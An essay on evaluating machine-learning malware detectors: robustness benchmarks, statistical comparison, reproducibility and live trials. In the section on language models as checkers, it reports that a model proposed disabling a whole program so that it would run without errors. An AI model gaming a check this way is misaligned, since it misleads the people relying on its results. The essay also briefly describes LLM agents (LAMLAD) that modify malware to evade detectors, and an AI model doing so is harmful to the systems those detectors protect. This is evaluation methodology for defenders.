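*EXE-Bench* ran such a test on 30 Windows detectors. It used 5,000 malicious programs from the EMBER test files and excluded packed programs, whose contents are compressed or encrypted, because altering them can break them. The attacker sees only the detector's score and may submit at most 500 versions of a file. The attacker makes ten variants at a time, keeps the ones that score as least suspicious, and builds the next ten from them. The attacks overwrite parts of the file that Windows does not use, or insert extra content, sometimes copied from benign programs. The changes range from a few bytes to several megabytes.

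| Detector | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER's features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads the first 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn, certified by blanking out random bytes | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BBDnn, certified by deleting random bytes | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| MalConv, certified by deleting random bytes | 0.96 | 0.14 |
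| NGramConv, a small network on raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The tree model and MalConv have the same F1 on unaltered files, so that score doesn't predict the gap between 0.80 and 0.18 under attack. ResNet18 failed even against the mildest attacks.

BBDnn's score of 0.79 is harder to interpret. The network reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and much of the inserted content probably landed beyond that point, where it could not affect the verdict. *EXE-Bench* itself raises this possibility. None of the attacks was designed around the limit, so the score may reflect the attacks' limitations more than the network's robustness.

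A certified detector classifies many altered copies or pieces of a file and takes a majority vote, which lets its designers prove that changes below a certain size cannot flip the verdict. Attacking the certified detectors directly would have taken too much computing, so they were tested only with transferred attacks, which are altered files built to fool some other detector. Transferred attacks usually work less well than direct ones, so the certified detectors' scores are probably too high. Even on this easier test, every certified version of MalConv scored below plain MalConv. One certified version of NGramConv raised the score from 0.06 to 0.15, but a direct attack could well erase that gain.

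A robustness score also needs to be reported with a false positive rate, because a detector that flags every file is impossible to evade. *EXE-Bench* set the thresholds of the six uncertified detectors to give a 1% false positive rate but left the 24 certified ones on majority vote. The BBDnn version that blanks out random bytes has the third-highest robustness score of all 30 detectors, but that score means little because the detector's F1 is 0.67. Flagging every file would give an F1 of 0.70, since about 53% of the benchmark's files are malicious.

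The 5,000 programs came from the same period as the training data, which favours the detectors, and the test did not cover packed malware. The attack that copied benign content was not designed to keep its changes small. Some files might have passed with less added, so the curves may overstate how well the detectors perform at small budgets.

### The ELSA competition

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network funded by the EU, ran a public competition for Android malware detectors at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in April 2025. According to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, it tested detectors against changes to feature vectors, changes to real apps, and drift over time. Testing the first two separately is a good design because it shows whether a defence against changed feature vectors also works against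 changed apps.

The winner, *DeepTrust* (2025), passes an app through a sequence of classifiers until a condition is met and one of them classifies it. Under attacks on feature vectors, its result was up to 266% better than the next-best entry's, or 3.66 times as high. That could mean detection rates of 18% against 5%, or 73% against 20%, so anyone choosing a detector needs the rates themselves, at a stated false positive rate.

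Entrants ran the organisers' evaluation code on their own detectors and submitted the results, according to ELSA's competition website. A shared attack makes the entries comparable, but teams have the attack and can tune their defences to it, and it isn't designed for any particular detector. Measuring how robust *DeepTrust* is would therefore require an attack on the rule that decides which classifier gives the verdict.

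### Do real attackers work this way?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that laboratory attacks bear little resemblance to those criminals use. They examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses image recognition to spot fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them and found 100 that might have been built to fool it. The tricks were simple, such as blurred or cropped logos and a missing company name. Phishers have used some of them for decades, and the researchers found no sign that attackers had calculated gradients to design the pages.

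One reason to expect this is that attackers are running a business and will use the cheapest method that works. The head of AI at the security company Sophos made the same point, asking why his team should prioritize this kind of attack when plenty of more common ones already get through.

A learned model is also only one part of a real defence. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, which look for automated behaviour, fake accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. An attacker has to get past all of them and usually cannot tell which one blocked the last attempt. An attack that needs hundreds of quick queries may never reach the learned model that researchers study. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers experimented on real systems, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing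 or intrusion detection.

They also doubt that the number of queries measures an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on the last of 42 days. The third-placed entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see what others did, so the number of days exaggerates their effort, but the query counts clearly leave out most of the work.

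This is a strong case, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue that defences against gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are not worth the resources they take. But Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed any attack good enough to leave it confident that the page was harmless. They acknowledge that they cannot prove their claim.

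An attacker needs some way to tell whether a change helped, but not necessarily the gradient. As *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out, an attacker can try random changes and keep whichever works best. *EXE-Bench* did not use gradients either, and MalConv still scored 0.18.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that all the commonly studied kinds of attack apply in practice, but that researchers often give the attacker more access than a real one would have. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many such threats do not justify the drawbacks of a robust model, though some do. Those drawbacks can be serious. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a Windows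 detector in which adding features can only make a file look more suspicious. This blocks a whole class of attacks, but it lowered the detection rate by 13% on average and raised many false alarms.

A sensible test includes several attackers of increasing strength and reports the results for each: one who makes simple changes without access to the detector, one who can query it a limited number of times, and one who knows everything about it. Results for the weakest attacker better predict how the detector will handle next month's malware, while results for the strongest show how badly it could fail if it became worth attacking. The strongest attacker should be included even if nobody has caught one yet, because the methods are public and Pierazzi and colleagues made their altered apps in minutes.

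### Malware that antivirus engines missed at first

Detectors can also be tested on malware that has evaded real antivirus engines. EMBER2024's challenge set holds 6,315 malicious files that the engines on VirusTotal missed at first and detected only in a later scan. Joyce and colleagues combined these files with the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test set and ran their baseline detector on the combined set.

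| Malicious files in the test | Number | Malware share | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.9% | not reported | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

Part of the fall in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.572 comes from the malware share, which dropped from 50% to about 2%. A lower share reduces precision, so PR AUC would have fallen even if the challenge files had been no harder to detect than the rest. To separate the two effects, a tester could draw 6,315 ordinary malicious files at random, mix them with the same benign files, and compare the resulting PR AUC with 0.572.

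ROC AUC does not depend on the share of malware in the test set, so a change in that share cannot explain its fall. The lower AUC means a random malicious file is about fifteen times as likely to score below a random benign one, with the chance rising from 0.3% to 4.6%.

The 2,709 files from new families were much easier to detect than the challenge files. Their PR AUC was 0.899, even though they made up a smaller share of the test, which should have lowered the score. A family that is new to the detector may still resemble older malware in its structure. The test also covers only 75 families, each with at least ten files in the test set and a name assigned by the labelling tool. About 16% of the malware in EMBER2024 has no family name, and rare or unnamed families may be harder to detect.

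The Android results show how much the choice of measure matters on such files. The Android-only detector had a ROC AUC of 0.910 and a PR AUC of 0.237 on the Android part of the challenge set. The general detector, trained on all six file types, had a lower ROC AUC of 0.870 but a higher PR AUC of 0.764. Both were tested on the same apps, so the malware share cannot explain the difference in PR AUC. The general detector must have ranked more of the malware above nearly all the goodware, which is what matters under a tight false-alarm limit. With only 256 malicious apps, though, a few benign apps with very high scores could account for much of the gap.

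The challenge set is probably easier than the situation it imitates. Its files come from all 64 weeks of collection, and the detector trained on files from the first 52, so its training data often included malware newer than the file being tested. Joyce and colleagues kept near-duplicates of challenge files out of the training data only within the same week, so a near-duplicate from a week later could remain. The set also leaves out the hardest malware, which no engine recognised even at the second scan and which the labelling rule counts as benign.

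Since the dataset records when each file first reached VirusTotal, a tester can remove the overlap by keeping only challenge files from the last 12 weeks. If the files are spread evenly over time, that leaves about 1,200, enough to measure recall at a fixed threshold to within about three percentage points. The test would still measure recall on malware written to evade products other than the detector being tested.

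## Comparing detectors and reporting the result

Papers that propose a new detector usually include a table showing that it beats several older ones, often by a percentage point or less. A margin that small can come from differences in the files, differences in tuning, or chance.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes comparisons of intrusion-detection algorithms with conflicting results. One ranks random forests first with 99.9% accuracy, ahead of convolutional and recurrent networks at 98%. Another ranks deep feed-forward networks first, and a third ranks recurrent networks first. Le attributes the conflict to the test designs, which differ in ways known to shift scores by more than the margins between the algorithms.

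Comparing a new detector with a rival's published figures is unsafe, even on the same dataset. Merilehto (2026), in *Malware Detection based on API Calls*, rebuilt a published detector that counts which Windows functions a program calls, and ran it on the original dataset. All four versions scored 0.9 to 2.0 F1 points higher than originally reported, probably because of different random splits and software versions. A new detector that beat the published figures by one point might therefore be no better than the old one. It is safer to rerun every detector on the same training, validation and test files, as *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) set out to do for published Android detectors.

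### Baselines and tuning

A comparison also needs a simple, well-run baseline. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, took published tests of neural networks and added ordinary models that the original researchers had left out. One of the networks was HCC, which its creators had tested with monthly retraining on two Android datasets. Liu and colleagues ran CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, through the same test. These are the average F1 scores in percent:

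| New labels per month | HCC, APIGraph | CatBoost, APIGraph | HCC, AndroZoo | CatBoost, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| 100 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| 200 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| 400 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 85.8 | 82.2 |

CatBoost won seven of the eight comparisons. The original study included boosted trees, but they scored only 77.9 on APIGraph with 50 labels, 12 points below CatBoost. So including the right kind of baseline isn't enough unless it is also set up well. CatBoost also did worse on AndroZoo with 400 labels than with 50, which makes me doubt that any lead of two or three points in this table is solid.

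Complex models sometimes outperform simple ones. On a set of Google Play apps, a neural network that uses the structure of an app's code did about as well as a random forest until mid-2019 and better on most later test batches. The network took 20 hours to train, compared with 89 seconds for the random forest.

Researchers tend to try more values for their own detector's settings, such as the number of trees, than for those of its rivals. *ADAPT* (2025) instead tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and judged them on validation files. This gives every method the same number of trials, although 200 trials explore one setting thoroughly and five settings only thinly. Giving every network the same settings, rather than the same number of trials, can be unfair because a value that suits one network may work badly for another.

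### When a gap is noise

Suppose detectors A and B scan the same 1,000 malicious files. A catches 950 and B catches 940, so A's recall is one percentage point higher. Only the files that one detector catches and the other misses affect this difference. If A alone catches 30 files and B alone catches 20, there are 50 such files. If the detectors were equally good, each of the 50 would be equally likely to be caught by either one. The standard deviation of A's lead would then be √50, or about 7 files, so its lead of 10 is 1.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large, for one detector or the other, about 20% of the time, so the difference may well be noise.

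With 10,000 files and the same rates, A would catch 300 files that B misses, and B would catch 200 that A misses. A's lead of 100 is then 4.5 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be chance. The rule of thumb, known as McNemar's test, is to divide the lead by the square root of the number of files on which the detectors disagree and to distrust any result below 2. The test assumes that the files are independent. If 30 files that only A catches are variants of one program, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 30.

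The network from *Bytes to Threats* (2026) missed 245 of 17,211 malicious files, while a rival called AvastNet missed 291. The two can disagree on at most 245 + 291 = 536 of those files, so the 46-file lead is at least 46/√536, or 2.0 standard deviations, and the choice of test files probably doesn't explain it. But AvastNet has a slightly higher ROC AUC, 99.68% against 99.61%, so which detector does better may depend on the threshold.

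That calculation also treats the two trained networks as fixed. But networks start from random settings, so training again with a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) gives a somewhat different detector. *PIDSMaker* (2026), a toolkit for intrusion detectors, trains each one five times by default and reports the spread as a percentage of the mean. By contrast, *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) reports 94% for its own method and 91% for a standard network, each from a single run, and leaves repeated runs to future work.

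Reporting the best of several runs is worse than reporting a single run, because it tends to overstate the detector's performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5 above it. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of detectors for unusual graphs, taking the best of three seeds instead of their mean added 2.57 points.

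Seeds are most useful if both detectors share them. Merilehto used each of three seeds to draw a new random split, then trained every version on it:

| Seed | F1, single calls | F1, pairs of calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.8677 | 0.8611 | 0.0066 |
| 21 | 0.8755 | 0.8702 | 0.0053 |
| 63 | 0.8720 | 0.8667 | 0.0053 |

The gap between the two versions has the same sign and almost the same size on all three splits, because a hard split is hard for both versions. Each version's scores vary by about 0.004 from run to run, nearly as much as the gap, so a reader who saw only the two means and their spreads would probably call it a tie. The three splits come from one collection, so this result is weak evidence about files from another year.

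With few random seeds, even a consistent lead can fail a significance test. *SEED* (2026) compares detectors seed by seed and reports *p*-values, where *p* is the chance of a gap at least that large if the detectors were equally good. Its method, also called SEED, beat CADE on AndroZoo with every seed, but *p* was 0.127, which the paper attributes to the small number of seeds. On APIGraph, the paper calls its method comparable to a rival even though *p* was 0.011, which is evidence of a difference at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

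Small test sets also tend to make detectors look better than they are, because they underestimate a low false positive rate (FPR) more often than they overestimate it. Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, calculated that a test needs about a million benign files to measure the low FPRs of real products to within half their value. About 10,000 malicious files are enough to measure recall to within 1%.

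### Easy tests cannot separate good detectors

More accurate detectors take more files to tell apart. Suppose a new detector makes 10% fewer errors than the old one, and the two disagree on half as many files as the old one gets wrong. If the old detector's error rate is *e*, the new one makes 0.1*en* fewer errors on *n* files, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(0.5*en*). The difference reaches two standard deviations at *n* = 200/*e*, which is about 56,000 files if the old detector is 99.64% accurate and about 740 if it is 72.8% accurate.

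Those two accuracies come from Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, who proposed making the test harder instead of larger. Companies care about tiny improvements because their detectors run on hundreds of millions of machines, and Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting such improvements on ordinary data takes over 30 million files. Academic datasets that include the programs themselves usually have tens of thousands. Their method works like this:

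1. Take 184 common families of Windows malware, with 10,000 files each, and benign files from EMBER.
2. Train MalConv on one family at a time and measure its recall on every family. This gives a grid of 184 by 184 values.
3. Search at random for ten training families and ten different test families for which every pairing has a recall close to a target. The targets are 90% for an easy split, 50% for a medium one and 25% for a hard one.
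4. Repeat until there are ten splits at each level.

| Test | Boosted trees on EMBER's features | Short byte sequences | MalConv | MalConvGCT, an extended MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.64 | 94.87 | 91.14 | 93.29 |
| Easy | 99.08 | 79.48 | 85.88 | 83.43 |
| Medium | 90.80 | 66.06 | 63.81 | 61.51 |
| Hard | 72.80 | 58.52 | 44.73 | 33.49 |

Patel and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the splits are half malware, so labeling every file benign would score 50%. The lowest figures are more likely recall. The ranking also changes between tests, as MalConvGCT beats MalConv on the ordinary test but loses to it on all three harder ones.

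Ten splits per level also allow a proper significance test. Patel and colleagues favour the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between two detectors across datasets. With four datasets, a detector that wins on all four still gets *p* = 0.125. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six datasets, and with six the detector must win on all of them.

A score on a hard split doesn't predict how well a detector will perform in use, since nobody trains a detector for use on only ten families. The hard splits don't make the benign files any harder to classify, so they don't help compare detectors' false alarm rates. The family names come from AVClass, which often gets them wrong.

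Researchers have since looked for difficult files instead of difficult splits. On the EMBER2024 challenge set, the general detector of Joyce and colleagues has a PR AUC of 0.65 for 32-bit Windows programs and 0.32 for 64-bit ones. Bai and colleagues suggest measuring a family's difficulty by the number of antivirus engines that detect it and reporting results for each difficulty level. In their Android collection, more than 42 engines flag even the least-detected Cookiethief app, while none flag some of the Gigabud apps mentioned earlier.

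### EXE-Bench's single ranking

*EXE-Bench*, from July 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to compare Windows detectors on equal terms. It trains 30 of them on the same 749,986 EMBER files from 2017 or earlier, divided at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. One detector is a boosted-tree model on EMBER's features. Five are neural networks that work from the raw file, and the other 24 are certified versions of four of those networks. Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1:

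- **Release:** F1 on the random test files.
- **Time:** F1 on files from 2019 to 2022, with each period weighted by its number of files.
- **Attack:** the area under the curve of detection rate against the size of the attacker's changes.
- **Speed:** e^(−*t*), where *t* is the average time in seconds to check a file on an ordinary processor. A tenth of a second scores 0.90 and three seconds 0.05.

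The overall score is the plain average of the four. These are seven of the 30 detectors:

| Place | Detector | Overall | Release | Time | Attack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boosted trees on EMBER's features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2 | BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 3 | BBDnn, certified by voting over fixed-size chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
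| 7–10 | MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 22 | BBDnn, certified by deleting random bytes | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 25–26 | NGramConv, certified by deleting random bytes | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 25–26 | AvastStyleConv | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The boosted trees rank first on release, time and attack, and 14th on speed. *EXE-Bench* concludes that hand-built features still beat networks that learn from raw bytes. This conclusion fits the other evidence but rests on a single feature-based model.

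The release score hardly separates the detectors, since 26 of the 30 score between 0.91 and 0.99. It uses a random split, which puts relatives of the test files into the training set.

Scores that vary widely have the most influence on an equally weighted average, and speed scores range from 0.01 to 0.99. *EXE-Bench* checked this by leaving out one score at a time. Without speed, the BBDnn version that deletes random bytes rises from 22nd to 4th. Its speed score of 0.05 means about three seconds per file, which is too slow for checking every program a user opens but might be fine for email attachments. The time unit in the speed formula is also a choice. If the formula counted time in units of ten seconds, the same detector would score 0.74 for speed and 0.73 overall.

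The boosted trees' first place in *EXE-Bench* is also uncertain. They lead by only 0.01 when all four scores are counted, and the paper reports no repeated seeds or error ranges, so it is unclear whether another training run would reverse the order. Without the time score, the published figures put BBDnn ahead, 0.91 to 0.89.

**All networks had the same training settings.** AvastStyleConv scored 0.78 at release, but the version that deletes random bytes scored 0.97. AvastStyleConv was probably badly trained, since removing part of its input improved its score so much. *Bytes to Threats* reports an accuracy of about 98% for AvastNet, which is apparently the same design.

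There is a reasonable case for a single score. Buyers have to choose one product, and a fixed formula stops developers from advertising only their best measure. It also marks down a detector like MalConv, which looks excellent until it is tested on newer files. *EXE-Bench* defends the average by citing moderate agreement between the four rankings (Kendall's *W* of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement).

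That is weak support, since a *W* of 0.48 over four rankings corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.3 between any two of them. Averaging also lets speed make up for missed malware. AvastStyleConv ties with a version of NGramConv, even though their F1 scores on newer files are 0.03 and 0.63.

One alternative is to list the Pareto front, meaning the detectors that no other detector matches or beats on every measure. Berruz Chungata and colleagues use it to weigh accuracy against the resources needed for retraining. On *EXE-Bench*'s rounded scores, five of the 30 detectors are on the front: the boosted trees, BBDnn, the version of BBDnn that votes over chunks, MalConv and NGramConv. The detector that jumped from 22nd to 4th is not among them, because the boosted trees beat it on all four scores. I would publish the front and the separate scores, and let buyers choose their own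 weights, as users can on *EXE-Bench*'s website.

### Can anyone repeat the result?

Malware experiments are hard to repeat because the files are hard to share. The law restricts distributing malware, and most goodware is under copyright. Researchers therefore tend to publish hashes, which identify files without containing them, or extracted features. Anyone with only the hashes has to get the files from another source, such as VirusTotal, where Patel and colleagues put the price of a licence at $400,000 a year. Some files are no longer available. *EXE-Bench* recovered 99% of EMBER's labelled malicious files but only 87% of the benign ones. Features are easy to share, but researchers cannot use them to test a network that reads raw bytes.

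Missing or broken code also makes published results hard to reproduce. According to Heye and colleagues, Olszewski and colleagues (2023) spent over eight person-years checking 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences of 2013 to 2022. Only 298 came with code, data or other materials. The team got 46% of those to run, and 20% gave the published results. If both percentages are of the 298, the team reproduced the results of about 60 of the 744 papers.

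More recent work in a neighbouring field looks only somewhat better. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined 104 papers on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. Artefacts were publicly available for 59 of the papers. Of the 18 artefacts Chen ran, 10 completed their workflow.

Many conferences now award badges to papers whose artefacts pass a check by volunteers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the check is optional and usually comes after acceptance. The badges for working code certify only that the code can produce results, so an author could still publish numbers from a luckier run.

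Merilehto's reproduction went well by these standards. The original team had published 572 gigabytes of code and function-call records, and the four versions of the detector ranked in the same order when rebuilt. Merilehto gave the original work an A for reproducibility. But the reproduction kept the original's random split and its dataset of 97% malware, so it confirms the original number without making the test more realistic.

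Moon and colleagues found a starker case in ThreaTrace, an intrusion detector that flags suspicious processes and files. Its scoring code reproducibly gives a precision of 0.938 on one dataset, but only 7 of the detector's 994 alarms (0.7%) are on items labelled as part of the attack. The code counts a labelled item as found if an alarm is within two links of it, so it credits the 994 alarms with finding 12,847 items.

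### Language models as checkers

Heye and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to judge whether a paper's code will run, set up the code, and look for the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues list. The tool correctly judged whether the code would run for 72.2% of 126 papers. The code of 73.8% did not run, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate. The tool set up about 28% of the code that humans had managed to run. In one trial, the model proposed disabling an entire program so that it would finish without errors.

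It did better on pitfalls, with an F1 of at least 0.92 for seven of the ten. That test covered only about 20 papers. It also left out the two most common pitfalls, sampling bias and data snooping, because too few papers were free of them to train on.

The models in that study were small and are now old. In *ReproBridge* (November 2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 72% to 74% of 1,029 machine-learning results from the released code, and 92% to 94% after the code was reorganised for the purpose. The ranges come from using two different models to audit the work. Of 805 results from the released code that matched the published numbers, one auditor rejected 63 and the other 41, so a matching number was not always a valid reproduction.

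Cost is still an obstacle to reproducing results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an agent that checked 133 results, 68 of which were too expensive to reproduce in full. Of the 48 that ran successfully, three had outputs that were incomplete or didn't match the paper. Rerunning code would not have exposed ThreaTrace's scoring rule either, so a checker, human or not, also has to read the code that calculates the score.

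### What a report has to state

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Sources, dates and hashes of the files, by class | To look for shortcuts and duplicates, and to rebuild the dataset |
| VirusTotal threshold, scan date and treatment of grayware | To know what "malicious" means in this test |
| The exact split, and which kind of date it uses | To check that no training file is newer than a test file |
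| Malware share in training and test sets, and the share expected in use | To convert precision, F1 and accuracy to real conditions |
| How and on which files the testers chose the threshold | To rule out the use of test labels |
| The four outcome counts for each test period, with malware as the positive class | To calculate any other measure |
| Baselines, tuning trials per detector, and the result for every seed | To judge whether a lead is real |
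| Label budget, label delay and files sent to analysts | To know how much human work is behind the score |
| Threat model, and recall before and after the attack | To know which attackers the result covers |
| Code, software versions and each detector's score for each file | To repeat the test and compare detectors file by file |

The scores for each file are easy to publish but rarely available. A list of file hashes and scores contains no malware or copyrighted software, and it lets anyone count the files on which two detectors disagree.

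Leaving out one item can change what a headline figure means. Merilehto's best version is 99.29% accurate. Without the malware share, that sounds like a detector that is wrong about one file in 140. But 97% of the test files are malware, so a program that flagged everything would be 97% accurate. The detector catches about 99.8% of the malware and also flags 16.6% of the benign files. For a malware share *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

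accuracy = *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

If 1% of the files are malware, the same detector is 83.6% accurate. Out of 10,000 files, it flags about 100 malicious ones and 1,640 benign ones, so 94% of its alarms are false.

A false positive rate can mislead readers if the report doesn't say which class counts as positive. Merilehto follows the original paper in treating *benign* files as the positive class, and gives a false positive rate of 0.20% for the version that combines all the features. This means that the version misses 0.20% of malware, while it wrongly flags 21% of benign files.

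## Testing on live traffic

In a test on stored files, however careful, the tester decides how much malware to include and in which formats, and usually leaves out the files that antivirus engines disagree about. The files that reach a real company aren't selected this way. They include in-house tools, half-finished installers and programs too obscure for any archive, and the share of malware among them changes from week to week. A live test can also measure how long analysts take over an alarm and whether attackers alter their files once a new detector starts blocking them, which testers otherwise have to guess.

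### Running the detector silently

In a silent deployment, also called shadow mode, the new detector scans the same files as the existing protection and records its verdicts but blocks nothing. A badly chosen threshold then costs users nothing. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose the threshold on older files, freeze it together with the detector, and write down how long the trial will last.
2. Let the detector score each file on arrival, before the existing system removes anything. Otherwise it sees only the malware that the existing system missed, and its recall on those files says little about its recall overall.
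3. Keep every file with its score and arrival time.
4. Have analysts review every alarm.
5. Draw a random sample of the unflagged files and have the same analysts review it, mixed in with the alarms so that they can't tell which is which.
6. After a month or more, scan all the files again to pick up late detections.

A silent trial cannot show how attackers respond, because they don't notice the detector until it starts blocking, so the reviews have to continue after that point. Attackers could adapt quickly. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes LAMLAD, a pair of language-model agents that alter malicious Android apps without breaking them. LAMLAD got past detectors 97% of the time, after three queries on average.

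### Estimating recall from a sample

Reviewing every alarm gives the detector's precision directly. Recall also depends on how much malware the detector missed, which can only be estimated from a sample of unflagged files.

Suppose a company receives 20,000 files a day and runs a silent trial for 30 days, which makes 600,000 files. The detector flags 1,000 of them, and analysts find that 400 are malware. They then review 3,000 of the 599,000 unflagged files and find one malicious file. The estimates are:

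- missed malware = 599,000 × 1/3,000 ≈ 200
- recall = 400 / (400 + 200) = 67%

That estimate is based on a single malicious file. If samples of this size contained 5.6 malicious files on average, one sample in 40 would contain at most one. The detector may therefore have missed about 1,100 malicious files, or as few as five. The table gives the 95% range for this result and some others the same trial could have produced.

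| Unflagged files reviewed | Malware found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 100% | 35% to 100% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 67% | 26% to 99% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 50% | 22% to 89% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 67% | 52% to 81% |

If the detector really missed 200 malicious files, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 37% of the time, one 37% of the time and two 18% of the time. Chance alone can therefore move the estimate from 50% to 100%. Reviewing 30,000 files narrows the range, but at ten minutes a file it would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. The width of the range depends on how many malicious files the sample contains. With the same detector and ten times as much malware in the traffic, 3,000 files would contain about ten, and the range would be 52% to 81% with a tenth of the work of reviewing 30,000.

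Sampling more heavily among the files that scored just below the alarm threshold tightens the upper bound on recall but not the lower bound. Suppose that 9,000 unflagged files are such near misses. Analysts review 1,500 of them and 1,500 of the other 590,000 unflagged files, and find 25 malicious files among the near misses and none in the other sample. The near misses then contain about 150 malicious files, and almost certainly at least 97, so recall cannot be much above 80%, whereas the plain sample could not rule out 99%. But finding nothing in 1,500 files is consistent with about 1,200 malicious ones among the 590,000, so recall could still be close to 20%.

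### A field trial on Python packages

*One Detector Fits All* (December 2025) tested a detector of malicious Python packages on new uploads to the PyPI repository. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector's recall was 95% on a stored benchmark but 69% on 122,398 releases collected from PyPI over 80 days in late 2024.

Training the detector on disguised malicious packages also proved less useful on live releases than on the benchmark. On the benchmark, training on packages that the researchers had disguised raised recall on disguised packages from 24% to 87%. On the live releases, the version trained this way caught 246 of 354 malicious packages, and the ordinary version caught 242. Most real attackers had not used such disguises, which appeared in only 66 of the 254 packages that at least one version caught.

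The researchers then added the 2024 releases to the training data and tested the detector on another 91,949 releases, from 37 days in spring 2025. These are the results at four settings:

| FPR setting | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 20 | 9,152 | 2% | 91% |
| 1% | 180 | 36 | 781 | 19% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 124 | 81 | 53% | 43% |
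| 0.05% | 77 | 139 | 35 | 69% | 36% |

The researchers recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI's maintainers, which gave 2.48 true and 2.18 false alarms a day. The maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work, and in 2022 they dropped an earlier malware scanner because it raised too many false alarms. At one minute per alarm, the researchers estimate that the false alarms would take 15 minutes a week. But a maintainer has to open an alarm to learn whether it is false, and checking all 173 alarms would average about 33 minutes a week, more than the maintainers have.

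Nobody reviewed a random sample of the releases the detector passed. The 124 misses are only the packages that later appeared in two databases of known malicious packages, so the 43% recall is an upper estimate. If one in a thousand of the remaining releases was malicious, the detector missed about 90 more, and its recall was 30%.

A second trial, at a large software company, covered the 584 Python packages that some of its products depend on. These packages had 1,596 releases during the same 37 days. The researchers used the 10% setting, which they took from the PyPI results for those days rather than fixing it beforehand. The detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day.

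That is an FPR of 2.9%, not 10%, probably because companies depend on well-established packages. The researchers had also trained the detector on that kind of goodware, keeping only 2024 releases with at least an average score on a popularity ranking. The same threshold can produce very different false alarm rates in two places, which is a good reason to run a silent trial where the detector will be used.

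No one attacked the company's packages during the trial, so the trial can't be used to measure recall. The detector's 97% accuracy is the share of harmless releases that it let through. At the 0.1% setting, it flagged nothing and was therefore 100% accurate.

### Independent tests of antivirus products

Most buyers don't run their own trials and rely on laboratories that test finished products. These products combine learned detectors with signatures, cloud lookups and monitoring of what programs do when they run.

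AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) evaluated 20 Windows products on 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. Each product scanned the files with and without an internet connection. The testers then ran any files the product had not flagged, and counted a miss if the malware changed the system and the product did not undo the changes. The products stopped between 99.09% and 99.98% of the files, while offline scanning alone detected between 56.1% and 98.6%.

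The high protection rates are for malware that the companies had time to study. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with their latest updates. It also prefers widespread malware to exotic samples, and says in *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* that it therefore expects high rates.

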